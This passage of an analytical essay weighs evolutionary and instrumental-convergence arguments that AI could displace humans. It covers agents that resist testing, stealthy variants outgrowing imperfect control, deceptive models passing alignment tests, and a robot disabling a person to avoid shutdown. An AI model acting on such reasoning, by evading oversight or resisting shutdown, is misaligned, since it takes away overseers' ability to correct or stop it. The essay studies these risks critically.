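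Boudry responds that precaution has victims too, and blames it for tens of thousands of premature deaths from air pollution, because fear of radiation held back nuclear power and people burned fossil fuels instead. He allows that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve a special rule. The two sides differ fairly little in practice, since Boudry supports the other side's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents and thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, by accident or because someone releases it on purpose. He expects an arms race to follow, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which docile AI systems hunt down the feral ones. He also notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He mentions humans as an exception, because they drove several large animals to extinction, but the displacement argument rests on exactly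 that case. His reassurance therefore depends on the docile systems staying docile and keeping up with the feral ones.

On 10 July PNAS published a letter that asks for a way to tell the two scenarios apart. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators check five properties of an AI system together with the software around it:

- whether it can replicate or start new instances on its own;
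- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or other changes persist and pass to later versions;
- whether it has ways to produce variants, such as rewriting or merging;
- whether something selects among the variants, such as a benchmark, market performance or the evasion of controls;
- whether it can reach browsers, cloud computers, robots or the workflows of institutions.

Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent, like a breeder's pedigrees, and to release systems only under certain conditions. For example, agents must not obtain cloud computing by themselves or deploy themselves without supervision, and developers must be able to revoke any variant. These conditions are useful because it is easier to check whether a particular product makes its own copies than to settle whether AI in general is domesticated. However, Rana and Singh call for measurable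 thresholds, and the prohibitions they list contain no numbers. Many ordinary agents already have memory, a browser and competitors, so regulators would still have to decide how much of each property is too much.

### Breeding for ability

Most of the disagreement is about whether domestic animals are a good guide to AI. According to Müller and colleagues, breeders chose animals and plants for traits that did not affect human control, such as fur colour or the taste of milk. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which, according to the April paper, closes "the very gap that enables human control". A farmer who breeds cows for more milk remains cleverer than they are, but cows bred for skill at opening gates would need increasingly secure gates, and after enough generations no available gate might hold them.

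Boudry replies that programmers have improved chess computers for decades without making them harder to control, even though the computers now play far better than any grandmaster. This is a good counterexample to the claim that greater ability by itself brings a wish to escape. But being good at chess doesn't help a program get past its operator. The abilities that companies now want include writing software, finding security flaws and persuading customers, and these would help. The chess example therefore supports Boudry on motive, but Müller and colleagues have the stronger argument about means. A system that has the means to escape but no tendency to use them is safe until it acquires that tendency, whether through evolution or something else.

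The contrast with animals is also less sharp than Müller and colleagues make it. Breeders selected for docility as well as for milk and fur, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research itself says that domestication made animals more controllable. AI developers select for docility too, but it is unclear whether they can keep selecting for both docility and ability as ability rises. The breeding of sheepdogs suggests that this works over a modest range, but nobody has bred an animal that came close to human intelligence, so we can't learn from domestication whether it still works when ability approaches the breeder's own.

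Selection for one trait can change another, and language models provide a clear example. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had twenty agents at a time work on arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. All the agents used the same model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a task. Every answer earned 100 units of currency, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. The other had no fine, but agents paid one unit for every token they produced (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, using reworded copies of a profitable survivor's prompt. Nobody told the agents the rules or how well they were doing.

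After 25 rounds, average accuracy in the market that fined errors had risen from 37 to 94 percent. In the market that charged for tokens, it had fallen from 37 to 10 percent, while the average number of tokens had fallen from 309 to 160. Prompts in the token market had become orders such as "You are a silent calculator". That market did not reward accuracy, which fell because a model that doesn't write out its working gets more sums wrong. In a comparison group without selection, accuracy drifted up from 38 to 67 percent, though with ten runs the change was not statistically significant. The rewording itself therefore can't explain the fall in accuracy.

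The experiment supports the general mechanism behind Müller and colleagues' warning. A trait that people wanted disappeared because they selected for something else, although no person or AI planned it. However, Pilgrim and colleagues used only one model and chose two traits they already knew were linked, and few customers would knowingly keep paying for wrong answers. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. To apply this to the dispute about control, we would need to know the correlation between ability and resistance to control. If it is strongly positive, selecting for ability will tend to produce systems that resist control, unless developers select against resistance at least as strongly. If it is near zero, Boudry's comparison with dogs is a better guide.

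Boudry suggests that the correlation may even be negative. He cites the writer Will Rinehart, who finds that newer models score better on tests of alignment and argues that competition rewards companies for improving it. But a test score is evidence about alignment only if systems can't pass the test without being aligned. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, models a population of beliefs, each with a score on the alignment test and a separate true value, meaning its actual effect on the world. In the simulation, repeated testing can spread deceptive beliefs, which score well but do harm, through the whole population. Whether this happens to real models depends on how much test scores differ from true values, which the designer of a simulation has to assume.

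Judging systems by behaviour also has a simpler problem, which is that tests can miss rare failures. Suppose a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses. Ten thousand tests have about a 1 percent chance of revealing the failure, while a billion uses would produce it about a thousand times. Boudry answers that dog breeders also judged by behaviour for thousands of years and knew nothing about genetics. That is true, but a dog doesn't know when a breeder is inspecting it, and one dog's worst failure injures a few people at most, so breeders could learn from their mistakes without risking catastrophe.

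### A worked illustration

Simple arithmetic can show how much control is enough. The numbers here are only an illustration, and no experiment has measured them. Suppose that an AI variant which resists control scores 10 percent better than the other variants, so that people copy it 1.1 times as often. In each round, testers catch and discard a fraction c of its copies. Relative to the others, the variant then grows each round by the factor

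g = 1.1 × (1 − c)

If it starts with a share p₀ of the population, applying the earlier rule for natural selection n times gives its share after n rounds:

pₙ = p₀gⁿ / (1 − p₀ + p₀gⁿ)

With a starting share of 10 percent, the results are:

| Fraction caught each round (c) | Relative growth (g) | Share after 10 rounds | Share after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.100 | 22% | 93% |
| 5% | 1.045 | 15% | 50% |
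| 9.1% | 1.000 | 10% | 10% |
| 15% | 0.935 | 5% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 0.770 | 0.8% | practically 0% |

The variant breaks even when 1.1 × (1 − c) = 1, or c = 9.1 percent. The larger its advantage, the more copies testers have to catch. If resisting control improved the score by 50 percent, they would have to catch a third of the copies in every round to hold the variant steady.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports a much stricter requirement, that human control over AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete". On this view, any weaker control selects for systems that escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In the table, testers who miss 70 percent of the bad copies still almost eliminate the variant within ten rounds, but the table assumes that all resisting copies are equally easy to catch. Suppose that one system in a thousand belongs to a stealthier type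 that testers catch only 5 percent of the time. The easily caught type dies out, while the stealthier type grows by 4.5 percent a round and makes up half the population after about 157 rounds. Imperfect control can therefore work well against today's variants and still fail against one that is harder to detect.

In these terms, the dispute about breeding for ability is about whether c falls as systems improve. Suppose testers catch 30 percent of the variant's copies in the first round and one percentage point less in each round after that. The variant's share of the population shrinks for 21 rounds, to about 0.7 percent, and then starts to grow. The early decline would look like proof that the testing worked. In a population of a hundred systems, the variant could well have died out by then, but in a population of a million, about 7,000 copies would be left.

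The model's most important assumption is the 10 percent advantage. If obedient systems do better work or sell better, the variant's share shrinks even when nobody tests for it, which is roughly what Boudry and Friederich expect of the market. The model also has testers discard bad copies one at a time, whereas a real developer who found one might trace the cause and retrain the whole family. Nor does the model specify how long a round lasts. Fifty rounds would take many years if each were a new generation of large models, but might take an afternoon if each were a rewrite of a prompt.

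The model doesn't include new variants, which in biology come from random mutation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) develops the mathematics for a different case, in which AI systems design their own descendants and the changes have a direction. This could make the outcome much better or much worse than the table suggests, because a designer can aim for a system that is easier to control, or one that is harder to catch, without waiting for a useful change to arise by chance.

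### Humans and AI as one unit of selection

In all these scenarios, humans and AI remain separate. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg propose an alternative in which the two become a single unit of selection. Two ancient microbes merged in this way, and their descendants have reproduced together ever since as the complex cells that make up animals and plants.

Rainey sets out modest conditions for a merger between people and AI in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023). People and their AI devices would have to interact in ways that affect how well people survive and reproduce, and the interactions would have to keep changing as each side receives information from the other. Parents would also need to copy the contents of their devices to their children's devices. Selection could then act on the person and the device as a pair,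 and a device that helped its owner raise a family would spread along with the family. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that even if such a pair had some properties of an evolutionary individual, it would need further organisation to count as one mind.

An AI system that reached the next generation only through its owner's children would gain nothing by displacing people. But current AI systems don't spread that way. A company can update the model on millions of devices in one day, whether or not the owners have children, and can release dozens of versions while a child grows up. For the argument to apply, whatever the AI system inherited through families would have to matter more than all those updates. A merger between humans and AI could also leave one partner with very little independence. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy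 from food, descend from one of two ancient microbes that merged, and they can no longer live outside the cell.

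## Whether any goal brings the motives that evolution gave animals

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun think that AI systems would have no wish to take over if people kept full control over which systems get copied, so that blind selection never starts. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), they argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our past. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals gain status and leave offspring. But intelligence is only the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them to some goal, and it "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do".

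Zador and LeCun conclude from other intelligent animals that the urge to dominate goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. The comparison between male and female elephants is quite good evidence, since the sexes presumably differ much less in intelligence than in how often they fight.

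The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He says that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that humans have both intelligence and ambition because they evolved by natural selection, which is a competitive process. He also doubts that a machine could be brilliant enough to take over the world yet foolish enough to misunderstand what people asked it to do.

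These arguments show that intelligence does not give a system a goal. But people build AI systems to pursue goals, and having a goal may bring the motives that evolution gave animals.

### Goals that serve almost any other goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would by default have incentives to acquire computing power and other resources, because these help with whatever else a system is trying to do. He called these incentives "basic AI drives", though he did not mean that anyone would build them in.

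In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, better technology and more resources. Even an AI system whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would often have a reason to gather resources without limit and to remove threats, including people.

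Bostrom combines this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have more or less any final goal. So he separates intelligence from motivation, as Zador, LeCun and Pinker do, but he disagrees with them about whether that separation is reassuring.

Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", so it has a reason to stay switched on, although nobody gave it a survival instinct.

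### The exchange of 2019

LeCun shared the article online, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the discussion that followed. Russell described a simple model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. However small the chance of being switched off, the robot's best policy is to press the button, even without hatred or a love of power.

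A small extension of Russell's model shows what the two sides disagree about. Let p be the chance that someone switches the robot off, V the value of the coffee in its objective, and c the cost that the objective assigns to disabling a person. Pressing the button is worthwhile for the robot if

pV > c

In Russell's model c is zero, so any positive p is enough. LeCun mainly replies that nobody would build such a machine without "safeguard terms" in its objective, which would make c large. He compares Russell's robot to a car without brakes. He adds that people could insert new terms when they noticed bad behaviour, much as laws do for humans and companies, and that even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable. If all else failed, he argues, a second machine designed only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general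 ones.

Zador questioned whether disabling people would be the best plan. A robot that attacked humans would risk retaliation, and one powerful enough to ignore retaliation could protect itself in other ways, for example with an impenetrable shield around its off switch. Russell replied that he also wants to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off.

LeCun, who worked at Facebook, said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and gave this as an example of people correcting a bad objective. Russell took the same case as proof that a competent company had given a powerful system the wrong objective. Both descriptions are accurate. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, thought the disagreement came down to whether people can fix such mismatches, and suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success while Russell was not.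 Bengio also worried that someone would release a dangerous system out of greed or stupidity, even if safe designs existed.

By this stage LeCun accepted that a badly designed objective could lead to dangerous behaviour, and he no longer relied on the fact that AI systems did not evolve. He argued instead that people would design better objectives, or repair bad ones in time. He may be right, but his argument depends on developers being competent and on the system letting them make the repair. An agent that wants to keep its present goals has a reason not to let them.

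### A theorem about shutdown

Russell's robot example proves that one objective in one invented situation gives a reason to disable people, but it doesn't show how common such cases are. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, complains that everyone in the exchange missed this. He says they should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that a system will learn to seek power.

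*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) answers the question about the best policy mathematically. In a small example that shows the main idea, an agent has two choices. One leads to shutdown, where it stays for good. The other leads to a junction, from which it can reach any one of three lasting outcomes, A, B or C. A reward function gives every state a number, and the optimal policy is the way of choosing that earns the most reward over time.

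If the agent looks far enough ahead, the brief stop at the junction hardly matters, and the choice depends on which of the four final outcomes has the highest reward. If each is equally likely to be the best, the optimal policy avoids shutdown in three cases out of four, because shutdown is one of the outcomes and the other three lie beyond the junction.

The rewards don't have to come from any particular lottery. Any four different numbers, such as 10, 7, 3 and 0, can be distributed among the outcomes in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 10 in six of them. Turner and colleagues define "most" by reshuffling rewards in this way. They prove that, when several final states are available to an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run, most reshufflings make it optimal to end up somewhere other than any given one of them. This applies to A as much as to shutdown, but choosing shutdown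 rules out three alternatives at once, while going to the junction keeps those three open. In the video game Pac-Man, where survival leaves thousands of possibilities, most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, even if they are unrelated to the game's usual score.

Turner and colleagues define power as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals. Suppose each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A far-sighted agent can expect a reward of 1/2 after shutdown, because only one outcome is possible. At the junction it can expect 3/4, the average reward from choosing the best of three outcomes. By this definition, the agent gains power by avoiding shutdown.

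How far ahead the agent looks makes a large difference. Researchers express this with a discount rate γ (gamma), which is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. If the junction's reward is also a random number between 0 and 1, the chance that avoiding shutdown is optimal is

1/2 + γ/4

At γ = 0, the agent cares only about the next state, and the chance is 50 percent. The chance rises to 62.5 percent at γ = 0.5 and approaches 75 percent as γ approaches 1. An extremely short-sighted agent has no general tendency to avoid shutdown, however intelligent it is.

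The theorem by Turner and colleagues shows that someone can have reason to expect power-seeking from a machine without anthropomorphizing it. It proves much less about trained models, because it covers optimal policies in environments with a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. They expect their main conclusions to carry over but do not prove it. A trained model, unlike an optimal policy, also need not pursue reward at all.

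Developers also don't pick reward functions at random. In the small case, a quarter of the reshufflings make shutdown the best outcome, and a developer who wanted a system that accepts shutdown would try to choose one of those. The theorem implies that a carelessly chosen reward function will probably favor avoiding shutdown, but it doesn't imply the same about one chosen carefully.

Optimal policies do not necessarily seek power. In an example from Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. The action that leads to less power is therefore better for most goals in that environment. Turner and colleagues also say that there is no formal account yet of when power-seeking takes power away from others. The premise that AI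 will conflict with humans therefore needs a separate argument.

### What the philosophers dispute

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to a step in Bostrom's reasoning, arguing that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one, because trying would take time and would probably fail. Likewise, an AI system whose only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, since that would delay the milk.

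Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. He proves that in any single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. But he also finds that she generally leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her desires as they are, and towards choices that allow more choices later. The last tendency fits the small case above, where shutdown has an even chance of beating A alone but only one chance in four of beating A, B and C together.

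Gallow denies that this amounts to a tendency to survive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Playing leads to more later choices, so, other things being equal, a Sia who commits to a plan in advance will probably play. This is a valid counterexample to a bias towards survival as such, but it depends on a safe option that leaves her alive with nothing further to decide, much like Turner's shutdown state. When an agent at work faces shutdown, survival usually keeps its options open, so a bias towards plans with more later choices also favours survival.

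Gallow also warns against inferring "likely" from "more likely". A person who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to choose either. Similarly, a small bias towards getting rid of humans would not make that outcome probable.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the thesis that power is a convergent instrumental goal, meaning one that is useful for a wide range of final goals. He represents an agent's future as a tree of choices and chance events, and proves that several kinds of power are convergent instrumental goals. But he also proves that no such goal ranks all the options an agent might face. If one path leads to money and another to fame, it may be impossible to say which gives more power without knowing what the agent wants, and then the thesis can't be used to predict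 which path the agent will take. The thesis is more predictive for an agent that could get absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about the one it wants.

The theory is hard to test because its predictions are clearest for systems that could overpower everyone, which nobody has observed, and least clear for systems with modest opportunities, which researchers can study.

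Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that a prediction of catastrophe requires still more proof: one must show that a wide range of agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help with many of his own goals, he says, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In his view, an AI system would have to care remarkably little about anything besides its main goal to seek power to that degree. Slight misalignment isn't enough, since a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would also be misaligned.

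Thorstad reviews the usual evidence that training goes wrong. One agent, whose reward depended on how few dry tomato plants were visible, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another, trained to open chests, learned to collect keys for their own sake and neglected the chests. Thorstad thinks we can learn little from such simple systems about ones that understand human values. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. His general point is fair, and it answers people who expect almost any training mistake to cause catastrophe. But his test of GPT-4o is weak, because a system can answer an ethical question correctly and still act differently during a long task.

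Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) also dispute goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, they argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent only to take the means to the goals it has, not to keep those goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it no longer needs to take the means to it. They may be right about what rationality requires, but an agent that plans by its current goals can foresee that a changed version of itself would stop working towards them, and it can take steps to prevent the change. Those steps would obstruct its developers even if rationality did not require them.

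Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, finds a gap even earlier in the argument. Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and Sharadin argues that neither of the two accounts he considers supports Bostrom's conclusions about the dangers of AI. The debate remains open, and in a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne still list instrumental convergence among their challenges to the hope that people will succeed in aligning powerful AI.

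### How an instrumental goal differs from an evolved drive

Even if Bostrom is right, AI systems would not have the same motives as animals. The main differences are these:

| | Evolved drive | Instrumental goal |
|---|---|---|
| Does it end with the task? | No, it lasts through much or all of the animal's life | Yes, if the task has an end |
| Can something outweigh it? | Yes, as when a parent risks death to defend its young | Yes, if the agent has other aims that count for enough |
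| Does it bring territoriality? | In species whose ancestors left more offspring by defending an area | Only where control of an area helps with the task |
| Does it bring reproduction? | Yes, directly or through relatives | Only where more copies would help with the task |

LeCun believes that instrumental goals are also much weaker than built-in ones. His evidence is that orangutans don't try to dominate each other. But an animal that finds its food alone gains little from ruling others, so we shouldn't expect it to try even if instrumental goals are strong. An instrumental goal can be as strong as the goal it serves. Humans haven't had money long enough to evolve a specific craving for it, yet many people spend most of their waking lives earning it.

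The difference in origin affects what an AI system would resist. As LessWrong's page on *Instrumental convergence* explains, a planner can keep checking which action best serves its goal, so it does not need a separate survival drive. It would have no reason to resist being replaced by a better system that was ready to take over the same goal. An animal would resist a stronger rival even if the rival would look after its territory. The planner would, however, have a reason to resist developers who wanted to keep it running but change its goal.

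An instrumental goal also lacks some of the limits that evolution places on animals. A robin defends roughly as much ground as it can patrol and use, but a system with an open-ended goal might never have enough. It could also take land without any territorial feeling, much as people clear forests without hating the animals that live there.

Boudry worries more about selection than about instrumental convergence. He writes in Quillette that selection is a proven way to produce selfish creatures, whereas instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. He is right about selection's track record. Melanie Mitchell disputes one of those assumptions in her interview with Quanta Magazine. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will realise that it must survive to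 do its job. Mitchell replies that a person asked for a cup of coffee doesn't start to accumulate all the world's resources and make sure that nobody can stop them.

This is true, but the same person does look both ways before crossing the road. People have instrumental reasons to stay alive while they fetch coffee, and they keep those reasons in proportion because they care far more about other people than about coffee. Mitchell's example therefore supports Thorstad's argument that other aims can outweigh an instrumental one. It doesn't show that intelligent agents have no instrumental aims.

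### Scope, duration and the chess computer

LeCun's first reply to Russell in 2019 was that the robot has no further reason to survive once the coffee arrives, so its owner can then turn it off. This works for a single errand. Suppose instead that the robot must keep an office supplied for ten years, with 20 cups on each of 250 working days a year, or 50,000 cups in total. Suppose also that its objective treats disabling a person as being as bad as ten missing cups, and that there is a 1 percent chance that someone permanently switches it off at the start. For one cup, the expected loss from being switched off is 0.01 cups, far below the ten-cup penalty, so the robot leaves people alone. For the whole job, the expected loss is 500 cups, so disabling the person becomes worthwhile, even though the robot is no more intelligent and the penalty is the same.

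Developers could forbid the act outright instead of assigning it a penalty. No number of cups would then justify it, but they would have to specify everything that counts as disabling a person, including indirect methods such as locking a door.

In Gallow's example of the milk, a deadline removes the reason to hoard resources, but urgency can also lead to harm. Russell imagines a system that must cure cancer as quickly as possible and therefore gives tumours to every living person to speed up its trials. A shorter task leaves less time to accumulate power, but how much harm the system could do in that time depends on the scale of the goal and the limits on acceptable methods.

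The same distinctions help with Boudry's example of chess computers, which plan far ahead and have a clear goal yet never resist being turned off. On the board, these apparent counterexamples to instrumental convergence do behave as Bostrom would expect. Whatever the plan of attack, a program usually protects its king, keeps its other pieces and gives them room to move, because these things help in most positions.

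The chess program's goal and the actions it can consider are confined to the board. It cannot lock a door or copy a file, and it does not represent being unplugged as a way of failing to win. The example therefore barely tests the claim about instrumental goals, which applies to agents that can foresee an interruption and do something about it.

A better test would give the same goal to an agent that operates a whole computer and has to win a tournament lasting several weeks. It could learn from an email that the owner plans to shut the machine down before the final, and it might be able to change the schedule. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained models do such things. Chess programs show that people can build systems with superhuman ability and no motive to resist shutdown, as long as the systems' goals and available actions stay narrow. General-purpose agents are useful to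 companies largely because their goals and available actions are broader.

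## How species have displaced one another

The displacement argument begins with the claim that humans drove out other species because humans were more capable. Competition between species, such as for food or land, is a minor cause of recorded extinctions, and some of the more common causes involve no rivalry. Still, it is easy to imagine the past as a struggle between rivals. Boudry, for example, describes the loss of the great Ice Age mammals as a competition between a uniquely intelligent species and "several large and dumb animals". If most extinctions had happened this way, critics could fairly set the history aside, because AI systems are not competitors in the biological sense.

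### Competitive exclusion

Ecologists have a precise theory of how one species can eliminate another by competing with it. Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, reduced it to four words, "Complete competitors cannot coexist", and gave three conditions:

1. Two populations that do not interbreed occupy the same niche, meaning that they live in the same way on the same things.
2. They share the same territory.
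3. One multiplies at least slightly faster than the other.

The faster-growing population then replaces the slower one completely. The University of Michigan's *Competition and Resource Scarcity* describes the classic experiments, in which two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond creature, shared a bottle and the same species always won. Hardin also reports more than a decade of experiments with two species of flour beetle. One species always died out, but which one varied, even when the researchers kept conditions as constant as they could.

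Hardin compares competition to a bank with two depositors, one earning 2 percent interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes away one million, in proportion to what each of them has. The depositor earning 2.01 percent eventually has all the money, but if the two start with equal savings, it takes about 47,000 years for that depositor to reach 99 percent of the total.

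The mathematics goes back to a 1928 model by Vito Volterra, which Armstrong and McGehee (1980), in *Competitive Exclusion*, set out as follows:

(1/xᵢ) dxᵢ/dt = γᵢR − σᵢ

The left side is the growth rate of species i per member, and R is the amount of the resource that is still free. γᵢ (gamma) measures how much growth the species gets from the resource, and σᵢ (sigma) is the rate at which it would shrink without any. As the populations grow, they use up the resource and R falls. Each species stops growing when R falls to σᵢ/γᵢ, which ecologists call R*. The species with the lowest R* displaces the others because it keeps growing until too little of the resource is left to sustain them.

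Suppose species A has γ = 0.02 and σ = 0.1, so its R* is 5, while species B has γ = 0.03 and σ = 0.24, so its R* is 8. When food is plentiful, at R = 20, B grows by 36 percent per unit of time and A by 30 percent. But A can push the food supply down to 5, where B shrinks by 9 percent per unit of time, so A displaces B because it can live on less food.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the species affect each other only through the resource and that conditions are the same everywhere and at all times. In a simulation by Armstrong and McGehee, two predators coexisted indefinitely on a single prey species because the prey's numbers kept rising and falling. One predator did better when prey was scarce and the other when it was plentiful. Species that need different things can also coexist. According to *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* (2025), as many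 species can coexist as there are limiting resources, and many more where conditions vary from place to place or over time.

Competitive exclusion requires each population to turn a shared resource into more of its own members. It doesn't require intelligence or drives, and *Gause's Principle and the Effect of Resource Partitioning* (2013) applies it to molecules that copy themselves. Exclusion therefore doesn't support the capability premise, since one *Paramecium* species doesn't displace another by being more intelligent. People decide how many copies of an AI model to run, so models don't multiply by using electricity. AI could exclude humans in Volterra's sense only if it became self-sufficient and the same scarce resource limited both.

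### Recorded extinctions

Birds have the best extinction records. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* (Szabo, Khwaja and colleagues, 2012) lists 279 kinds of bird (141 species and 138 subspecies) that have died out since 1500. It counts every threat that caused at least 10 percent of a bird's decline, so one extinction can have several causes. Invasive species, which people had brought from elsewhere, contributed to 58 percent of the species extinctions, hunting to 52 percent and farming to 15 percent.

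Szabo and colleagues also recorded how the invaders harmed birds. They preyed on 117 kinds of bird, degraded the habitat of 31 and brought disease to 29, but competed with only six. The exact numbers are uncertain because the researchers had to infer the causes of some older extinctions from what was happening to other species nearby, but the gap between 117 and six is too large for a few mistakes to explain.

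Evidence that competition causes extinction is also weak among plants. *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions* (2016) finds no conclusive case of a native plant that died out solely because of alien plants. However, Peh and Bird warn in *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction* (2026) that extinction by competition may simply take longer. Trees can live for centuries and seeds can survive in the soil, so a plant species may be doomed long before its last member dies.

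For all species together, the share of extinctions attributed to invasive species depends heavily on how researchers assign causes. Peh and Bird examined 981 extinctions in the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), the standard database of extinction risk. They attributed 9 percent to invasive species alone and 13 percent to several causes that included invasive species. Invasive species were a likely or possible cause of another 13 percent, bringing the total to about a third. The website article *Invasive species & extinction* gives a figure of around 60 percent, from a 2023 report by IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses the state of nature. Peh and Bird also describe an earlier dispute in which a second analysis of the same data raised the share from 2 to 25 percent, and they cite an estimate that the cause is known for only about a quarter of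 extinctions. The broad pattern is therefore safer to rely on than any single percentage.

Ninety-one percent of the extinctions that Peh and Bird attribute to invasive species alone happened on islands. Many of the victims were *Partula* snails. People brought the predatory rosy wolfsnail to several Pacific islands to control the invasive giant African land snail, but it attacked the native snails too and wiped out 51 species in less than ten years.

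Extinctions across plants and animals have also been concentrated on islands. In *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, Wiens and Saban (2025) counted 102 genera (groups of closely related species) that have died out since 1500. Of these, 76 percent lived only on islands, although islands have only about 20 percent of plant and animal species. The count leaves out many losses because people had already caused numerous island extinctions before 1500, as Matthews (2026) points out in *Emergent patterns of island biodiversity*. Szabo and colleagues cite fossil evidence that Pacific islands lost around 2,000 bird species, most of them before 1500.

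### Present threats

Stolte (2025), in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, reports that Saban and Wiens compared 912 extinct species with the IUCN's threat levels for 163,000 species. Most of the extinct species were island molluscs and vertebrates that invasive species had wiped out, but most species threatened today live on the mainland and are losing their habitat. Saban and Wiens therefore warn against using past extinctions to predict future ones.

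A 2019 IPBES assessment is consistent with this pattern. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* (Pyšek, Hulme and colleagues, 2020) reports that the assessment ranked changes in land and sea use first among the direct causes of change in nature, and invasive species fifth. The ranking covers all kinds of damage to nature, not only extinction. Invasive species remain a serious danger on islands. *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* (2026) lists them among the main threats there, along with farming and the hunting, logging or collecting of wild species.

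Gorillas, the animals in Stuart Russell's version of the displacement argument, are endangered for similar reasons. People clear their forests and hunt them for meat, and Ebola has killed many of them, but people don't compete with them for the plants they eat.

Greater power does not always lead to more extinctions. Saban and Wiens found that losses of plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago, though humans have become far more powerful since then. Wiens credits the decline partly to people who work to save species, so what humans want has made a difference as well as how powerful they are.

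### The slitshells of the Coosa River

According to Stolte, most extinctions on continents happened in fresh water. One example is the loss of the slitshells, six species of snail that lived only in the Coosa River in Alabama. They lived on rocky shoals, where the fast current carried oxygen to their gills and kept the rocks free of silt, so they could graze on algae and lay their eggs there.

Between 1914 and 1967, the Alabama Power Company built a series of dams along the Coosa River to generate electricity. Behind each dam, the water rose over the shoals and formed a long, deep lake with hardly any current. Silt settled on the rocks, and the snails lost their food, nesting places and much of their oxygen. All six species died out, as did many other snails in the river. Nobody hunted them or wanted them gone, and most people who used the electricity had probably never heard of them.

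The company had the engineering skill to change the whole river at once, and the change removed something that the snails could not live without. This is how the conflict premise describes the danger from AI. Although the company and the snails both depended on the flow of the river, this was not competitive exclusion. The snails took nothing that the company needed, and the company did not displace them by multiplying faster. A snail that could live on half as much algae would not have lasted much longer.

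Few extinctions have a single cause. Habitat loss can kill every member of a species directly, but it can also help invasive species and diseases establish themselves or give hunters easier access (Sodhi 2009). Deforestation is still the leading cause of recorded local extinctions, and Sodhi cites a prediction that Southeast Asia could lose up to 21 percent of its forest species by 2100.

### Large mammals and Neanderthals

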